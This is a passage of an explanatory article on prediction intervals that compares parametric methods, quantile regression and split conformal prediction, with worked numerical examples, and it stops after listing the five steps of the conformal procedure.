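# Conformal prediction and quantile regression: distribution-free prediction intervals compared with parametric methods

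## What is a prediction interval, and how does a parametric model produce one?

A prediction interval is a range of values that should contain one future observation with a stated probability, such as 90%. For example, the reference range beside a blood-test result is usually a 95% prediction interval for a healthy person. When the outcome is a category, the equivalent is a prediction set, a list of labels that should include the right one. Methods for building intervals differ mainly in what they assume. Parametric methods calculate the interval from an assumed family of probability distributions, most often the normal, while quantile regression and conformal prediction do not assume such a family.

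R. A. Fisher published an interval for a new observation from a normal distribution in 1935. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, tentatively trace the term "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Proschan. Proschan derived Fisher's interval again and preferred to keep "confidence interval" for statements about population parameters.

### Predicting an observation and estimating a mean

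Suppose 20 independent observations from a normal distribution have a sample mean of 50 and a sample standard deviation of 10. Fisher's 90% prediction interval for the 21st observation is

50 ± 1.729 × 10 × √(1 + 1/20), or about 32.3 to 67.7.

The multiplier 1.729 comes from Student's t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which has 90% of its probability between −1.729 and 1.729. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation and the 1/20 for the error in the estimated mean.

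A confidence interval for the mean omits the 1. It runs from about 46.1 to 53.9 and estimates the population mean, which is fixed but unknown. It is much too narrow to use as a prediction interval. If the true mean and standard deviation are 50 and 10, only about 30% of new observations fall inside it. The gap between the two intervals grows with the sample size, because more data make the estimate of the mean more precise but do not reduce the variation between individuals. With 2,000 observations, the confidence interval shrinks to roughly ±0.4, while the prediction interval stays near ±16.5.

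In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2007) apply Fisher's rule to 19 counts from 1900. For each count, students of Emanuel Czuber made 100 draws from an urn of six balls and recorded how often ball number 1 came up. The counts average 16.53 with a standard deviation of 3.32, and the 95% interval for the 20th count includes the whole numbers from 10 to 23. The 20th count was 16, so the interval contained it even though counts of this kind are only approximately normal.

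The 90% describes the procedure, not a particular pair of endpoints. Before anyone collects the data, the sample mean, the sample standard deviation and the new observation are all uncertain, and there is a 90% chance that the interval will contain the new observation. Once the sample is collected, the endpoints are fixed. If the true standard deviation is 12, the interval from 32.3 to 67.7 will contain the next observation about 86% of the time, and nobody could know that from the sample. Shafer and Vovk explain this in terms of bets, where odds that were fair before the data came in may no longer be fair afterwards.

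### Coverage, width and exchangeability

Coverage is the probability that the interval contains the outcome. Write α for the miscoverage level, the share of outcomes that may fall outside, so that α = 0.1 means a 90% target. Write X for the inputs of a case (also called features or covariates), Y for its outcome and C(X) for the interval. The usual requirement after n past cases is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

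*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls this property marginal coverage. The probability is an average over all kinds of new cases and over the data used to build the interval. Conditional coverage, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) defines it, is much stronger because the same probability must hold separately at each value x of the inputs.

The difference appears whenever the noise is heteroscedastic, meaning that its spread varies with the inputs. Suppose outcomes are normal, with a standard deviation of 5 for half of all cases and 15 for the other half. A method that assumes one constant spread will estimate a standard deviation of about 11.2 and give every case a 90% interval of ±18.4. That interval contains practically every outcome in the quiet half but only 78% in the noisy half. Marginal coverage is 89%, so someone who checked only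 that figure would see almost nothing wrong, even though the interval misses noisy cases more than twice as often as it should.

Tian and colleagues call an interval method exact if its coverage equals 1 − α whatever the unknown parameters are, conservative if its coverage is always at least 1 − α, and asymptotically correct if its coverage tends to 1 − α as the sample grows. Fisher's interval is exact for normal data, even with three observations.

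An interval that includes every possible value always contains the outcome, so prediction intervals are judged on width, the upper endpoint minus the lower, as well as coverage. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman, 2021) uses average width as the simplest measure of how informative the intervals are. If two methods have equal coverage, the one with narrower intervals is more informative.

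Any statement about a future case also requires an assumption about how it relates to past ones. The weakest such assumption in common use is exchangeability. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that every order of the same values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, though they are not independent, because dealing one ace makes another less likely. A series with an upward trend is not exchangeable, because later values tend to be larger. In addition to exchangeability, parametric methods normally assume a family of distributions, and often a particular form for how the outcome depends on the inputs.

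### The linear-regression interval

Ordinary linear regression extends Fisher's interval to outcomes with inputs. For a new case with inputs x, the interval is

ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + x′(X′X)⁻¹x).

Here ŷ is the regression's prediction. The vector x lists the new case's inputs, with a 1 in front for the intercept. In this formula, X is the matrix whose rows list the inputs of the n training cases in the same way. The residual standard deviation s estimates the spread of outcomes around the regression line. It is the square root of the sum of squared residuals divided by n − k − 1, where k is the number of inputs. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution with n − k − 1 degrees of freedom and depends on α. As before, the 1 under the root accounts for the new outcome's own noise. The term x′(X′X)⁻¹x measures how poorly the training data determine the line at x. In the earlier example, which has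 no inputs, X is a column of 20 ones, so this term equals 1/20 and the formula reduces to Fisher's interval.

*Prediction Intervals* (Brunner, 2020) gives a short proof that uses each assumption at a different step. The prediction error is the new outcome minus ŷ. If the mean is linear in the inputs, this error averages zero. The error combines the new outcome's noise, with variance σ², and the error in the fitted line, with variance σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x. If the new outcome is independent of the old ones, these variances add. If the noise is normal, the total error is too, so dividing it by its standard deviation gives a standard normal variable. The true σ is unknown, but if the noise variance is constant, s, estimated from the old cases, can replace it, and under normality the resulting ratio follows a t-distribution exactly. Rearranging −t < ratio < t gives the interval.

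Penn State's course notes *SLR Estimation & Prediction* include a regression of skin-cancer mortality on latitude for 49 US states. The predicted rate at 40 degrees north is 150 deaths per 10 million people, with a 95% confidence interval of 144.6 to 155.6 for the mean rate at that latitude and a 95% prediction interval of 111.2 to 188.9 for a single location. At 28 degrees, far from the average latitude of 39.5, the confidence interval is nearly three times as wide, but the width of the prediction interval only increases from about 78 to 82. The term x′(X′X)⁻¹x rises from about 0.02 to 0.15, which is still small compared with the 1 it is added to. The width of the prediction interval therefore comes almost entirely from s, which is the same for every case, so the interval cannot represent noise that varies from place to place.

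The normality assumption also matters far more for predicting than for estimating. With a large sample, the confidence interval remains approximately valid even when the errors are clearly not normal. The University of Texas at Austin's *USING STATISTICS* attributes this to the central limit theorem, since the fitted mean is a weighted sum of many outcomes, and such sums are close to normal even when the outcomes are not. A prediction interval, however, is for a single new outcome, so it depends directly on the shape of that outcome's distribution.

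### From regression to neural networks

The same procedure works with a much more flexible model. One picks a family of distributions for the outcome, uses the model to compute the distribution's parameters from the inputs, and takes the 5% and 95% quantiles as the endpoints of a 90% interval. The simplest version, called the plug-in method, uses the fitted parameters in place of the true ones.

The plug-in interval ignores the error in the fit, and Tian and colleagues report that under regularity conditions this puts coverage off by order 1/n. In the example with 20 observations, the plug-in interval is 50 ± 16.4, and intervals built this way cover about 87.5% of new observations instead of 90%. Coverage is 79% with 5 observations and 89.5% with 100. For normal data, the t multiplier and the extra 1/20 correct the shortfall exactly. For other families, a bootstrap can help. It simulates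 many data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and records where a simulated new outcome falls in the refitted distribution. Using these positions to adjust the nominal quantile reduces the coverage error to order 1/n².

**Mean-variance networks.** In 1994 Nix and Weigend proposed a neural network with two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training minimises, summed over the training cases,

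½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x)),

which is the negative logarithm of the normal density, up to a constant. The first term penalises a large variance and the second penalises a variance too small for the actual error. The 90% interval is μ(x) ± 1.645 σ(x). This drops two assumptions of linear regression, the straight line and the constant variance, and it keeps the normal distribution. It is also a plug-in method, with no allowance for error in the fitted weights.

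Training a network to predict both the mean and the variance can fail. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023), in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*, explain that the network can lower its loss by raising the variance where its initial errors are large. The high variance reduces the weight of those errors, so training corrects them less and less. They reproduced an experiment with 1,000 points from a sine wave of height 0.4 and noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The network failed to learn the wave, even with longer training, although a similar network trained on squared error learned it well. Holding the variance constant at first and training only the mean solved the problem. Nix and Weigend had already recommended this, but their advice is often overlooked. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) describes another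 remedy, in which the network outputs μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of the mean and variance.

Large networks also have the opposite problem. A network that can fit every training point has residuals near zero, so the loss pushes its predicted variance towards zero too. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) call this variance overfitting in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. They found that many existing training methods did well if the variances were rescaled after training using held-out data. Without rescaling, the intervals were far too narrow on new cases.

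**Deep ensembles.** One way to allow for error in the weights is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions differ. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five mean-variance networks, each trained on all the data from its own random starting weights. They treat the five predicted normal distributions as an equally weighted mixture, then replace the mixture with one normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. The combined variance is the average predicted variance plus the variance of the five means. If the networks predict 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56, each with a standard deviation of 10, the combined variance is 100 + 18 = 118, and the 90% interval is 50 ± 17.9.

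The 100 is aleatoric uncertainty (noise in the data, which more data cannot remove), and the 18 is epistemic uncertainty (ignorance about the right model). An older shortcut trains plain networks on squared error and measures uncertainty only by their disagreement, which leaves out the noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got better results on a test problem with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve by learning the variance. Their method still assumes a normal distribution, and they suggest a heavier-tailed distribution or a richer mixture where that is too restrictive. Five networks trained from random starts are only a rough stand-in for all the models that the data allow, and no theorem guarantees that their spread has the right size.

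**Bayesian prediction.** Bayesian statistics handles uncertain parameters by averaging over them. It starts from a prior distribution over the parameters θ, updates this with the data D to a posterior distribution, and computes

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

This is the posterior predictive distribution, and its quantiles give the interval. Laplace derived such a distribution for binomial data in 1774. Averaging over θ makes the distribution wider than the plug-in version, and for normal data with the standard uninformative prior it gives Fisher's interval again. The method assumes the family p(y | x, θ) and the prior. If both are right and the integral is exact, the method involves no approximation. According to Dewolf and colleagues, Bayesian methods guarantee marginal coverage only in that case.

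**Gaussian processes.** Here the integral has an exact solution. A Gaussian process assumes that any finite set of outcomes is jointly normal, with a mean function and a covariance function that the user chooses. The covariance function fixes how strongly the outcomes of two cases go together, typically more strongly the closer their inputs lie. Let y be the training outcomes, μ their prior means and Σ their covariance matrix; let μ\* and Σ\*\* be the prior mean and variance of the new outcome, and Σ\* its covariances with the training outcomes. Then the new outcome is normal with

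mean μ\* + Σ\*ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − μ) and variance Σ\*\* − Σ\*ᵀΣ⁻¹Σ\*.

The interval is narrow near the training points, where the subtracted term is large, and widens to its prior width far from them. Because the training outcomes y do not appear in the variance, the width for a given covariance function depends only on where the inputs lie. A noisy region gets wider intervals only if the user has built varying noise into the model. Dewolf and colleagues warn that a covariance function that does not suit the data will in general give invalid intervals. Inverting Σ takes time proportional to the cube of the number of cases, so larger problems need approximations. Dewolf and colleagues had to leave exact Gaussian processes out of their tests on data sets of about 41,000 and 52,000 cases.

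A Bayesian neural network puts a prior on the network's weights and commonly assumes normal noise of fixed variance around the output. The posterior has no closed form, so variational inference approximates it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, and Monte Carlo methods approximate it with samples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that the quality of the result depends on how crude the approximation is and whether the prior is correct. A prior over thousands of weights seldom reflects a considered belief about them.

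Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found a much cheaper route. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each step, so that the network does not lean too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at prediction time. One runs the same input through the network T times, each time with different units switched off, averages the outputs, and computes

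predictive variance = variance of the T outputs + 1/τ.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes that feed into one another. The noise variance, 1/τ, is the same for every input, so this form of the method assumes constant normal noise. Its value follows from the dropout rate, the number of training cases, the strength of the weight penalty and a prior length-scale, most of which the user sets. The dropout distribution is a convenient substitute for the posterior, and Gal and Ghahramani expect the resulting approximate predictive distribution to have many peaks, which a mean and a variance describe only partly. An interval of mean ± 1.645 standard deviations therefore adds another approximation. In a later variant by Kendall and Gal, the network also predicts the noise variance, which removes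 the assumption of constant noise but not that of normality.

### What a correct model supplies

A parametric model that fits the data gives a whole distribution for the next value, not just one interval. In the example with 20 observations, the probability that the next value exceeds 70 is about 3%, which may matter more than any interval if 70 is the height of a flood wall. The same fit gives nested intervals at every coverage level without retraining, such as about 43 to 57 at 50% and about 20.7 to 79.3 at 99%.

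A parametric model can also use prior knowledge. With only 5 observations, again with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, Fisher's 90% interval is ±23.4. If long experience with the measuring instrument has shown that the standard deviation is 10, the interval narrows to ±18.0. In richer models, priors and covariance functions can encode prior knowledge, such as the fact that an outcome repeats every year. Dewolf and colleagues expect this to help most when there are very few data.

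A parametric model can also use data more efficiently. Sluijterman and colleagues recall the classical result that in large samples no consistent estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. The advantage is largest in the tails, where the endpoints of an interval lie. For normal data, the usual large-sample formulas imply that estimating the 5% quantile directly from the ranked observations takes about 1.9 times as much data as estimating it through the mean and standard deviation. For the 0.5% quantile, it takes about 5.5 times as much. The simplest interval that needs no family of distributions runs from the smallest observation to the largest. With continuous data and 20 observations, its coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. Reaching 99% this way takes 199 observations, whereas Fisher's formula gives a 99% interval from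 20, or even from three.

Small models have this efficiency when their assumptions are correct, but a neural network does not gain it just by outputting a normal distribution. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model on samples of 30 to 500 cases. With small samples, the predicted variance of a single mean-variance network collapsed during training.

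### What a wrong model does to the interval

This reliance on the family of distributions is also the method's weakness. Errors in the spread affect the intervals most directly. If a model estimates the standard deviation at half its true value, its 90% intervals cover 59% of outcomes, while an estimate of double the true value gives intervals that cover 99.9% and are twice as wide as necessary.

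Errors in the assumed shape of the distribution are harder to notice, because they can cancel out at one coverage level but not at another. Suppose a normal model has the correct mean of 50 and standard deviation of 10, but the outcomes follow a right-skewed distribution, an exponential that starts at 40. The model's 90% interval, 33.6 to 66.4, covers 93% of outcomes, but it starts well below the smallest possible outcome, and all the misses lie above it. The 99% interval ends at 75.8, and 2.8% of outcomes lie beyond it, nearly three times the intended 1%. Thin tails make the 99% interval too wide instead. If the outcomes are spread evenly around 50 with the same standard deviation, none is more than 17.3 from the mean, but the normal 99% interval extends 25.8 to each side.

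More data does not fix these problems. If the true distribution is not normal, a larger sample brings the fitted distribution closer to the best normal approximation, but the coverage still settles at the wrong value. Dewolf and colleagues give two main reasons why intervals miss their stated coverage in practice: assumptions are violated, and many methods are valid only in the limit of infinite data.

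Quantile regression trains a model to output the interval's endpoints directly, without assuming a family of distributions. For a 90% interval, the endpoints are usually the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome for the given inputs. Conformal prediction takes any trained model, measures its errors on labelled data kept out of training, and uses the ranking of those errors to set the interval. If the held-out and new cases are exchangeable, the interval has marginal coverage of at least 1 − α.

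## How does quantile regression estimate an interval?

The τ-quantile of an outcome is the value below which a share τ of outcomes falls, so 5% of outcomes exceed the 0.95-quantile. A conditional quantile is the same thing for cases with particular inputs. If F(y | x) is the probability that a case with inputs x has an outcome of at most y, then

q_τ(x) = the smallest y for which F(y | x) ≥ τ.

Ranking the observations gives a sample quantile when there are no inputs. With inputs, ranking usually fails because the data contain few cases, often only one, at any exact value of x. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, solved this by treating the sample quantile as the solution of a minimisation problem, which extends to regression in the same way that the mean extends to least squares. Statisticians already knew the median case. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years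 on*, traces regression on absolute errors back to Boscovich in the 18th century and Edgeworth in 1888, but knows of nobody before the mid-1970s who had considered modelling other quantiles this way.

### The pinball loss

For an outcome y and an estimate q, the pinball loss is

ρ_τ(y, q) = τ(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. At τ = 0.95, an outcome one unit above the estimate adds 0.95 to the loss and an outcome one unit below adds 0.05, so the total loss is lowest for a high estimate that few outcomes exceed.

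Calculus shows exactly how high. The expected loss is

L(q) = τ ∫_q^∞ (y − q) dF(y) + (1 − τ) ∫_{−∞}^q (q − y) dF(y).

Raising q slightly reduces the cost of every outcome above it at rate τ and increases the cost of every outcome below it at rate 1 − τ. For a continuous distribution, a share 1 − F(q) lies above and a share F(q) below, so

L′(q) = −τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The expected pinball loss falls as q increases while F(q) is less than τ and rises once F(q) is greater, so it is lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile. This is true whatever family F belongs to. The argument applies separately at each x, so the function with the lowest expected pinball loss is the conditional quantile.

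Suppose the observations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and τ = 0.7. At q = 4, the three smaller observations contribute 0.3 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.8 and the largest contributes 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, for a total of 6.0. The total is 6.5 at q = 3 and 9.0 at q = 10. The total is linear between observations, so the minimum is at an observation, and the estimate is 4. If the largest observation were 1,000, the estimate would still be 4, but the mean would rise from 4 to 202.

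### From two quantiles to an interval

For a 90% interval, one fits the model at τ = 0.05 for the lower end and at τ = 0.95 for the upper end. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that an interval between the true conditional quantiles would have conditional coverage, and its width would vary with the noise. In the earlier example, the true quantiles lie 8.2 either side of the mean in the quiet half (standard deviation 5) and 24.7 either side in the noisy half (standard deviation 15). The average width is 32.9, compared with 36.8 for the constant-width interval.

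The endpoints can also be at different distances from the mean. The true quantiles for the exponential outcomes that start at 40 are 40.5 and 70.0, whereas the normal model gave 33.6 and 66.4.

Adding the two pinball losses shows how the method balances width against misses. For endpoints l and u, the sum multiplied by 2/α equals

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the interval).

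This is the interval score, which Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021) use as one of their training losses in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*. At α = 0.1, moving one endpoint outwards by a small distance adds that distance to the score for every outcome and subtracts 20 times that distance for each outcome still beyond the endpoint. The move therefore lowers the average score only while more than 5% of outcomes lie beyond that endpoint.

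### Lines, forests and networks

Linear quantile regression assumes that

q_τ(x) = b₀(τ) + b₁(τ)x₁ + … + b_k(τ)x_k

and chooses the coefficients that minimise the total pinball loss on the training cases. Each level has its own coefficients. If the noise grows with x₁, the upper line comes out steeper than the lower one and the interval fans out. Because the loss is made of straight pieces, the fit is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

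For any noise distribution, the fitted line has nearly the target share τ of the training outcomes below it, but this is not guaranteed for new cases. Koenker shows that if the model has p coefficients, including an intercept, and at most p points lie exactly on the line, the number N of the n training outcomes below it satisfies N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n. With 100 training cases, 3 coefficients and τ = 0.95, between 92 and 95 outcomes lie below the line.

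The model is linear in its coefficients, so the inputs may include powers or splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces) that let the quantiles curve. Koenker and colleagues estimated growth charts this way from 2,305 Finnish children, each measured about 20 times between birth and age 20. The leading parametric method of the time assumed that a power transformation would make heights at each age normally distributed. Its default settings smoothed the curves too much. A more flexible version closely matched the quantile regression, but its parameters varied erratically with age, and its estimates of growth rates for older children were much less stable.

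Quantile regression forests do not use the pinball loss at all. An ordinary random forest grows many decision trees, each on a resampled version of the data, and averages the training outcomes in the leaf that a new case reaches. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, keeps every outcome in the leaf instead of only the mean. In each tree, the training cases that share a leaf with x get equal weights summing to one, and all others get zero. Averaging over the trees gives weights wᵢ(x), and the estimated distribution is

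F̂(y | x) = the sum of wᵢ(x) over training cases with Yᵢ ≤ y.

Suppose the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 get weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for a new case. The cumulative weight passes 0.7 at the third outcome, so the 0.7-quantile is 3. With equal weights, it would be 4. The same forest can estimate quantiles at every level. On ozone data, Meinshausen found that some days could be predicted five times as precisely as others. The endpoints of a forest's interval are always training outcomes, so the interval can never extend beyond the largest one. Romano and colleagues found that forest intervals were often wider than necessary.

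A neural network replaces the linear formula with a flexible function and minimises the pinball loss by gradient descent. Romano and colleagues use one network with an output for each endpoint, so that the endpoints share most of their parameters and training takes less computation than with two separate networks.

### In what sense the method is distribution-free

Quantile regression makes no assumption about the distribution of the noise, which may be skewed or heavy-tailed and may change shape from one x to another. The linear version does assume that each quantile is a linear function of x. If the true 0.95-quantile is U-shaped, a straight line will be too low at both ends of the range and too high in the middle. In a large sample, about 95% of all outcomes will still fall below the line because the model includes an intercept, so marginal coverage looks right even though conditional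 coverage is wrong. Quantile forests and neural networks remove most of this restriction, but they need enough data near each x to learn the quantile's shape.

The coverage guarantee is also weaker than "distribution-free" suggests, because it holds only in the limit of large samples. Bassett and Koenker derived the large-sample distribution of their estimates. With a fixed number of inputs, coverage approaches the target as the sample grows. Meinshausen proved that the forest's estimated distribution converges to the true one under certain conditions, but his theorem gives no rate of convergence. Among other conditions, the leaves must hold more cases but a smaller share of the data as the sample grows, and the true distribution must change gradually with x. Romano and colleagues stress that such results apply to specific models under regularity conditions and do not guarantee coverage in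 a finite sample.

The shortfall in a finite sample can be large even when the linear model is correct. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied linear data with normal inputs, d of them, and n training cases. They proved that when d/n is small and both numbers are large, a fit at a level τ above one half covers about

τ − (τ − ½) · d/n

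of new outcomes. With ten cases per input, a 0.9-quantile covers 86%. A 0.95-quantile covers 90.5%, so if the lower endpoint misses equally often, a nominal 90% interval covers only about 81%.

Errors in the slopes are the main cause. They make the endpoint too low for some cases and too high for others, and in the tail of a distribution these errors do not cancel. If the upper endpoint for normal data is half a standard deviation too low, 12.6% of outcomes exceed it instead of 5%. If it is half a standard deviation too high, 1.6% do, and the average of the two is 7.1%.

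Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated this bias with 300 cases and a 0.9-quantile. They found no problem with one input and a visible bias with 15 or 30, and with 90 the error rate was more than twice the intended 10%. A simple remedy is to fit a higher quantile level. By Bai and colleagues' formula, a fit at level 0.944 with ten cases per input covers about 90%. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level by leave-one-out cross-validation, which checks each training outcome against a fit that excludes it, and their method computes all n checks in about the time of a single fit. With more than one input per ten cases, even a level close to 1 was not enough, and they also had to shrink the coefficients with a penalty. Another of their corrections adds a constant to the endpoint. Their guarantees are still asymptotic, but they hold when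 the number of inputs grows in proportion to the sample size.

Overfitting makes the problem much worse. A model flexible enough to pass through every training outcome has zero pinball loss at every level, so its two endpoints can coincide. Bai and colleagues proved that in a linear model with many more inputs than cases and symmetric noise, gradient descent reaches a fit that covers about half of new outcomes, whichever quantile it was meant to estimate. Large networks can come close to this, and in tests the coverage of their intervals is often far below the target. Stopping training early or penalising large weights helps, and conformal calibration can correct the endpoints afterwards.

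### Quantiles that cross

Fitting each quantile level separately can put a lower quantile above a higher one at some x. Straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, which is harmless far from the data but a contradiction within it. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) points out that crossed quantiles imply negative probability densities. If the two endpoints of an interval cross, the interval is empty.

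Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, attribute crossing to estimation error and to a model whose form is wrong. Their remedy, rearrangement, is to estimate the quantiles at many evenly spaced levels for a given x and sort the results. Suppose the estimates for two neighbouring levels are 42 and 40, and the true values are 41 and 43. Sorting gives 40 and 42, which reduces the errors from 1 and 3 to 1 and 1. Chernozhukov and colleagues proved that the sorted curve is closer to the true one than the original, for any sample size. Sorting does not correct a bias that all the levels share, so they also recommend a rich enough set of inputs.

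Crossing can also be prevented during the fit. *A Roof Over Risk* (2026), a study of Hungarian house prices, describes constraints that keep each predicted quantile above the one below it at every observation. With 500 observations and five levels, that adds 2,000 inequalities. Neural networks can avoid these constraints by predicting one quantile directly and adding or subtracting positive gaps to get the others. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (2026) estimates survival-time quantiles jointly and keeps them in order, whereas an earlier method trained a separate network for each level.

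Joint estimation also makes it easier to obtain intervals at different levels. A parametric fit provides them all, but a standard quantile regression for a 90% interval gives little information about the 99% interval, which needs two more fits. Feldman and colleagues, following earlier work, train one network on quantile levels drawn at random between 0 and 1, so that it can later estimate the quantile at any level.

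### Scarce data in the tails

Being able to ask for a 99% interval does not mean the data can support one. In large samples, the standard error of an ordinary sample quantile is

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q),

where f(q) is the density of outcomes at the quantile. The density is low in the tails, so the error there is high. With 400 normal observations and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is about 0.6 for the median, 1.1 for the 0.95-quantile and 2.4 for the 0.995-quantile. On average only two of the 400 observations lie above the 0.995-quantile, and in a regression those few must also determine how the endpoint changes with the inputs.

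Assuming more structure can help. In 1997 Xuming He proposed a location-scale model, in which

q_τ(x) = μ(x) + σ(x)z_τ.

The centre μ and spread σ vary with the inputs, but the noise has the same shape everywhere, so every case helps to estimate the tail value z_τ. The quantiles cannot cross as long as σ(x) is positive. Assuming a fixed noise shape makes the method less general, and Chernozhukov and colleagues note that much real data does not fit the model.

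### The pinball loss and conditional coverage

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the pinball loss gives the true conditional quantiles and therefore conditional coverage. With limited data some error always remains, and minimising the loss does not necessarily confine it to where it harms coverage least. Feldman and colleagues simulated a majority group with 80% of cases and a minority group with noisier outcomes. At a 90% target, a network trained on the pinball loss covered 80% of the majority and 68% of the minority. With the true quantiles, an interval's width is independent of whether it contains the outcome, so they added a penalty for any dependence between the two. Coverage rose to 86% for the majority and 83% for the minority. The average minority interval widened from 6.45 to 9.33, while the majority's barely changed.

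*Colorful Pinball* (Chen and Li, 2026) traces part of the problem to the pinball loss. Suppose the estimated quantile at x is off by a small amount ε, and let f be the density of outcomes at the true quantile. Coverage at x is then off by about fε, so the squared coverage error is about f²ε², while the expected pinball loss rises by about ½fε². The loss therefore gives too little weight to inputs where the density is high, where a small error in the endpoint changes coverage most.

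In the earlier example with a quiet and a noisy half, setting the upper endpoint 1 unit too low reduces the share of outcomes below it from 95% to 92.6% in the quiet half, but only to 94.3% in the noisy half. The density at the quantile, f, is three times as high in the quiet half. For small errors of equal size, the squared coverage error is therefore nine times as large there, but the extra pinball loss is only three times as large. Multiplying the loss in each half by its f makes the extra loss nine times as large too.

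The density is unknown, so Chen and Li estimate it from two neighbouring quantiles. If the 0.88- and 0.92-quantiles are close together, 4% of outcomes are packed into a short range and the density must be high. The weight is

w(x) = 0.04 / (q̂₀.₉₂(x) − q̂₀.₈₈(x)).

The method works on the absolute errors of an already trained model. A network first learns the three quantiles of the error with the ordinary loss. Its output for the 0.9-quantile is then retrained with the weighted loss on a second batch of data, and a third batch is used to add a conformal correction that ensures marginal coverage. Because a gap close to zero would produce a very large weight, the more stable version of the method caps the weights and mixes in some of the ordinary loss.

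Chen and Li tested the method on eight data sets of about 12,000 to 69,000 cases, with a 90% target and 20 repetitions. The true coverage at each x cannot be observed in real data, so they grouped similar cases and measured the mean squared difference between each group's coverage and 90%. The stabilised version had or tied for the lowest error on all eight data sets. On the wave-energy data, the error fell from 0.0030 with the ordinary loss to 0.0012, which corresponds to a fall in the typical deviation from 5.5 percentage points to 3.5. Without the cap and the mixing, the weighted loss did slightly worse than the ordinary one on the superconductivity data and equalled it on video transcoding. Training the three quantiles together without the weights helped little, so the gain seems to come from the weighting.

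Estimating the weights adds error, and in theory the method converges more slowly than ordinary quantile regression as the data grow. Coverage can also remain well below the target for some cases. On data from a simulated naval propulsion plant, coverage in the worst-covered slice of cases rose from 80.0% to 83.2%, against a target of 90%.

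## Why does conformal prediction reach its coverage with any model?

A parametric interval has its stated coverage if the assumed family is right, and quantile regression approaches its target coverage as the sample grows. Conformal prediction reaches its target with any base model (the trained predictor it starts from) and any sample size, provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. The proof uses a fact about ranks. If 20 exchangeable numbers are all different, the last one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest.

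### Origins

Conformal prediction began as a way to attach a degree of confidence to a classifier's predictions. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, modified the support-vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between two classes depends on only some of the training cases, called support vectors. In a simple version given by *Machine Learning* (2025), one adds the new case to the data, labels it first black and then white, and fits the machine each time. If the new case is a support vector when labelled black but not when labelled white, the prediction is white, and the confidence is one minus the share of support vectors in the black fit. With 5 support vectors among 100 cases, the confidence is 95%. The confidence is high because few cases are support vectors and, if black were the true label, the new case would be no more likely than any other to be one.

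Vovk studied in Moscow under Andrey Kolmogorov, who worked on what makes a finite sequence random. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the nonconformity score to that work. In Kolmogorov's approach, an element of a sequence is atypical if a very short computer program can single it out. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. They published the book with Gammerman in 2005, and it became the field's standard reference.

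The early versions of conformal prediction refitted the model for every candidate outcome of every new case. In 2002 Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced a much faster version, called inductive or split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and sets some data aside for calibration. It is now the most widely used version. Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and colleagues later popularised conformal methods among statisticians in the United States.

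### The procedure

Split conformal prediction has five steps.

1. Train the base model on one part of the data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the outcome y fits the model's prediction for inputs x. For numerical outcomes, the simplest choice is the absolute error, |y − ŷ(x)|.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, which played no part in training.
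4. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. For a new case with inputs x, keep every outcome y for which s(x, y) ≤ q̂.

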